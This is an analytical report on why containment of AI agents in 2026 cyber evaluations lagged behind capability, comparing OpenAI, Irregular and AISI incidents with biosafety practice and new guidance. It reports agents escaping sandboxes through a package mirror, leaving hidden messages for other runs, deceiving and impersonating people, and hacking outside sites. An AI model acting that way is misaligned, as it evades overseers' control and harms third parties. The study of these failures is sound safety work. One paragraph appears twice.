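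The agents in AISI's test also dealt with people, so an imitation of GitHub would need maintainers who answer emails and become suspicious of malicious code. Testers could have other models play the maintainers, but the testers would have to anticipate whom the agent might contact. Imitation sites seem much more practical when an agent only needs to read documentation and download known tools. The server that supplies them should need no outside connection, which would avoid the weakness that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory.

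### What the new guidance makes containment depend on

Governments and companies have also written guidance for testers, but most of it bases containment on criteria other than measured capability. If it used measured capability, a new score could prompt a review of the sandbox before an accident did.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, mainly for senior leaders who authorise hacking tests. The publication focuses on tests in which an agent can execute code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the model's safeguards have been reduced or disabled. These criteria are easy to apply in advance because a team knows what access it has granted and which safeguards it has changed, even when it doesn't know how capable the model is. Capability matters less directly, through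 threat modelling. The directorate wants testers to work out how an agent could misuse its access, which they can't do well without some idea of its skills.

The ten American practices of 16 October are for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents, so capability helps decide who should follow them, but the practices do not become stricter with a higher score. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits is important because AISI had never told its agents not to deceive strangers, but their conduct would clearly count.

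The agencies also recommend infrastructure that testers use once and discard, which would have removed many of the messages that agents left for each other at OpenAI. They say operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. This is sensible but might not have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory was blocking outside requests on 6 July, two days before agents found a new way out. The agencies' advice to attack the controls before relying on them addresses the problem more directly. They caution that testers should use AI systems for these attacks only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

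AISI describes its best-practice paper of 12 October as a view of the practices that developers most urgently need and of how the institute will work with industry to develop them. The paper is therefore more a plan for future standards than a rule specifying which sandbox a particular score requires.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, which cover only reinforcement learning, make the most practical connection between capability and containment. They rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends using checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, from the training run itself to repeatedly attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, including a web cache. A general hacking score indicates that an escape is plausible, but this exercise tests whether a recent version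 of the same model can escape from the actual environment. The next version may still escape even if the last one failed to, and the exercise needs its own secure environment.

The guidelines also call for monitors that can pause a run automatically, which would remove the half-hour wait in the August rule, and for transcripts that nobody can alter. OpenAI's larger aim is a safety case for training. In September, it called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but the requirement is still the company's own.

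On 1 December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed linking safeguards more directly to capability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability rises. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

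The proposed measure of capability is a weak point. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Anyone choosing a sandbox would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations, because predicting text well is a very indirect sign that a model will spend 34 hours looking for a way around an obstacle.

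## Which institutional processes explain the gap

By July 2026, strong results on hacking evaluations had changed who could use a model far more than they had changed the machines testers ran it on. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI then discovered, within eight days of each other, that models under test had attacked outsiders. Their accounts point to different causes. Of the six explanations in the table, only inherited settings has some support in every case.

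"Documented" means an organisation involved has acknowledged the problem. "Inferred" means the known facts fit the explanation but nobody responsible has confirmed it. "Unsupported" means no evidence supports the explanation, or the evidence is against it.

| Explanation | OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Irregular's tests for developers | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies aimed at release | Inferred: most safeguards for High models depended on release or large-scale internal use | Unsupported: the prompts assumed a closed network | Unsupported: AISI has no models to release |
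| Settings inherited from weaker models | Inferred: the controls reflected an older view of the threat | Inferred: the open connection outlasted several models | Documented: AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access |
| Responsibility split between teams | Documented: leaders of the response did not know what other staff had seen | Unsupported: nobody had noticed anything to pass on | Unsupported: security and evaluation staff worked together within minutes |
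| Unchecked assumptions between developer and contractor | Unsupported: OpenAI ran the tests itself | Documented: Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular | Unsupported: AISI opened the connection deliberately |
| No clear rule for stopping a run | Inferred: OpenAI later promised to clarify who decides | Unsupported: nobody faced the decision during the runs | Unsupported: AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
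| Pressure from releases or competition | Inferred: two employees allege it, but the main model had no planned release | Inferred: Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results | Unsupported: the test compared two cyber ranges |

### Release policies and inherited settings

The safety frameworks' focus on release may explain the gap at OpenAI, where most of the framework's requirements did not apply to the research model because the company never meant to sell it. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone consulted the framework when setting up ExploitGym, so a better framework might have made no difference.

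AISI's experience is the best evidence that release policies don't explain the gap in every case. The institute sells nothing and had written guidelines specifically about sandboxes, yet it left its agents connected to the open internet.

AISI acknowledges that its judgement was outdated and says its settings had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". That may be why nobody objected. But testers who copy a common setting also adopt the judgement behind it, including any assumption about how capable the models are.

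That may be why nobody objected. But testers who copy a common setting also adopt the judgement behind it, including any assumption about how capable the models are.

OpenAI's network rules varied by workload because, the company says, workloads had different needs, such as browsing or software packages. It does not describe any step at which someone asked what the model could do with that access. At Irregular, an early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each found that they could reach the internet, so newer models were repeatedly placed in environments that nobody had rechecked.

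As a remedy, SC Media's commentary on testing contracts proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records engineers keep when they change live software. The receipt would show which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what had changed. A reviewer could then see that someone had approved an open connection two models ago.

### Teams, contractors and deadlines

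The people who first saw OpenAI's warnings did not pass them on. OpenAI's technical report gives one reason: agents' behaviour may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The alert of 27 June is an example. A security responder can explain a port sweep as part of a hacking test, but an alignment researcher might have worried much more about supposedly separate agents leaving each other messages.

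OpenAI is now writing escalation triggers, one of which is unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The June finding would have met this trigger, because the responders had already identified the message board. The trigger would probably have helped more at that point than any capability score.

AISI also had separate security and evaluation teams, so dividing the work does not by itself cause failure. But AISI's alert was easier to interpret because data was leaving the institute's systems, whereas OpenAI's responders saw activity inside their own network.

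Whether OpenAI lacked a rule for stopping runs is less clear. The on-call staff may have had no rule, or they may have had one and decided that the port sweep did not meet it. OpenAI has not published any stopping rule that applied in June, and its later promise of clearer rules is consistent with both possibilities.

The unchecked assumption about the network is enough to explain the gap in Irregular's tests. The relationship between developers and evaluators may have made anyone less likely to check it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and face possible conflicts of interest. A contractor in that position may hesitate to delay a customer's results, though NPR does not claim this happened at Irregular.

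Anthropic has since put more of its expectations in writing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, outside testers must now have the model look for flaws in the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the real tests begin. They must also check for impossible tasks. The search for flaws uses the model's own ability to check its containment, so testers do not have to work out network settings from a benchmark score.

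Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks for testing, and that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations would take up more of developers' staff time and could interfere with their release schedules. Such short deadlines could easily explain why nobody read the transcripts of day-long runs, but they don't explain why nobody checked the network, which would have been much quicker.

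The evidence of pressure at OpenAI is mixed. The company resumed cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, which looks hasty, but it has not explained why it resumed so soon. A planned release cannot be the whole reason, because the main model had no planned release. Competition can also affect how a company assigns its staff. After its own incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, so it evidently already had capable people but had assigned them to other work.

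### Evidence from inquiries and employees

Most of the evidence so far comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so they could not test the explanations about divided teams and stopping rules, which depend on earlier events.

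Some of the best outside evidence comes from an Australian parliamentary inquiry, although it concerns a different breach. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learnt of it. OpenAI says that no personal health records were involved.

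OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more.

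Kwon's admissions are stronger evidence than an ordinary company statement because he made them to a parliament and they were against OpenAI's interest. They show that OpenAI missed another intrusion between the late-May sighting and the June alert, and that it was slow to tell the victim. They don't explain why the model could reach the Medicare site.

The committee gave the government early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). In its letter, the committee treats the breach as proof that Australia needs stronger safeguards for its data. The letter makes recommendations, but the committee has not made a finding about which process at OpenAI failed.

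Besides Alabama's subpoena, other state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. Neither step is a finding of wrongdoing. The documents could settle several open questions, including who heard about the agents' internet access in May and who approved the restart on 7 July.

The claim about release pressure is still an allegation by the two anonymous OpenAI employees who spoke to the New York Times. OpenAI's published reply does not address what the employees say executives told them. The employees' emails could confirm that they gave a warning, but it would take more evidence to link the executives' answer to the July tests.

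### How far containment lagged behind capability

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. It required virtual-machine sandboxes for all workloads in the affected research environment 165 days later, on 20 July.

AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 in the 5.4 months before OpenAI changed the sandboxes. AISI's older estimate, a doubling every eight months, gives a factor of 1.6.

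These factors are only indicative. The estimate describes the best models from several developers on AISI's own tasks, under a token limit, and a model's chance of escaping may not grow at the same rate as task length. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models had already outperformed the trend by May. OpenAI changed the sandboxes in response to the intrusion, so the end date is also partly accidental. The lag might have been much longer without the intrusion.

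Virtual machines are an imperfect marker too. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines beneath their containers, but the one that reached the internet still had to go through Artifactory. If OpenAI had required stronger sandboxes in February but kept Artifactory, the agents might still have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI also cut off outbound access on 20 July, which was probably the more important change.

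For the first 110 of the 165 days, until 26 May, the High rating was the main published reason to tighten containment. A rule linking capability scores to sandboxing could have shortened this period. For the last 55 days, OpenAI had direct evidence that agents were getting past its network limits, so it no longer needed a forecast of that risk. The delay in this period came from how staff handled the evidence.

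AISI published its Mythos Preview result in April and announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. The gap is 154 to 183 days, depending on the day in April, and task length would have grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 in that time. But AISI stopped the affected evaluations on 28 July, so it used the old settings for only 89 to 118 days after the result, enough for task length to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. It spent the remaining 65 days investigating the incident and building something safer, with its riskiest tests on hold, so it would be unfair to count those days as neglect.

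Good test environments also take a long time to build. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The newspaper gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably for a fast run, since Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours. At the February rate, task length doubles in slightly less than five months. A sandbox designed for today's models may therefore be outdated when it opens, so engineers would do better to design for the models they expect by then.

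### The comparison with laboratory biosafety

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes assess the hazard before work begins and choose one of four biosafety levels accordingly. They consider how easily the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. They also consider the planned procedure, because growing large quantities of a virus is riskier than testing a swab for it. For higher-risk work, a biosafety committee or officer usually reviews the plan, so the researcher who wants the result does not decide alone.

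Much of this carries over to AI testing, where the danger also depends on the procedure. AISI matched its network controls to the procedure, but it gave the hacking tests the loosest controls. Requiring independent approval would also have helped, because someone outside the evaluation team would have had to approve the open connection.

Biologists have ways of working with hazards they do not yet understand. In early 2020, when little was known about the new coronavirus, official guidance called for a higher biosafety level for growing the virus than for routine diagnostic work. A laboratory that modifies a microbe starts from the known hazard of the parent strain and adjusts for the change. Testers could similarly base a new model's containment on its predecessor's results, add a generous margin, and loosen the limits only after the first tests.

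The parallel is weaker for measuring the hazard. A biologist can learn a good deal about a virus from its patients, relatives and genome before growing any, whereas testers learn what a model can do mainly by letting it try, and the result depends on the tools and time they give it. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings used. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary more as tests move from a single model to several agents. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared what they had learned, and a score for one agent working alone would not have measured what they could do together.

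Biosafety barriers mainly have to withstand accidents and wear, whereas a sandbox may have to withstand a model that deliberately searches for its weakest point and leaves instructions for later models. The institutions that support sandboxing are also much newer. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the voluntary US practices from October as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

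Even an established system fails when people are wrong about what they are handling. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after live virus, which colleagues believed they had inactivated, reached a laboratory with lower containment. Irregular's open network was a similar mistake. Even if a committee had approved a closed network for those tests, the agents would still have been online unless somebody had checked the connection.

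### Were these ordinary security errors?

The strongest rival view is that capability scores have little to do with these failures. OpenAI let many workloads share one credential, Irregular left a network open, and AISI monitored a hacking test with general-purpose alerts. A competent security reviewer would object to all of these regardless of the model's score. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and Claude entered several systems through weak passwords or none. OpenAI's technical report stresses that basic measures such as minimal privileges and strong authentication remain vital, and that gaps often come from human error.

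Supporters of this view can also argue that tying containment to scores could make testing less safe, because engineers might leave a network open when a model scores low. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun closing networks by default, which avoids that risk.

This view fits Irregular's tests very well. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents it disclosed in July to a misconfigured third-party environment, and the company still blamed operational security after it had also identified alignment problems. Setting a capability threshold does not make people close a connection they believe is already closed. A high score might have prompted someone to look again, but a routine check before every run would have taken less effort and been more reliable.

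It fits OpenAI's case only in part. The shared credential and the unheeded warnings were ordinary failures. But a package mirror with its own outside connection is a standard design, and agents defeated it by finding flaws that its maker did not know about, so normal maintenance could not have fixed them. The mirror became an unsafe exception because the agents had become good enough to break it, and a rule denying such services to High models could have removed the route in February.

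The ordinary-error view is weakest for AISI, because nobody there misconfigured the network. AISI chose open access, and whether that choice was a mistake in July depends on what the newer models could and would do. If AISI had been required to reapprove the setting after the April result, someone would have had to consider that question three months before the incident. AISI might still have answered it wrongly, because it was relying on the models' good behaviour as well as their limited skill.

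Even with better security practice, live supervision would still be necessary. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, endorsed established security fundamentals but also called for real-time oversight, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

Incidents continued after the summer's reforms. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. The events involved a company called Trajectory Labs and took place during an alignment evaluation, which examines a model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability, so stricter rules for cyber tests alone would not have covered them. A capable model has the same hacking skills in every test, so testers need to consider those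 skills whenever they give it a connection, even in tests unrelated to hacking.
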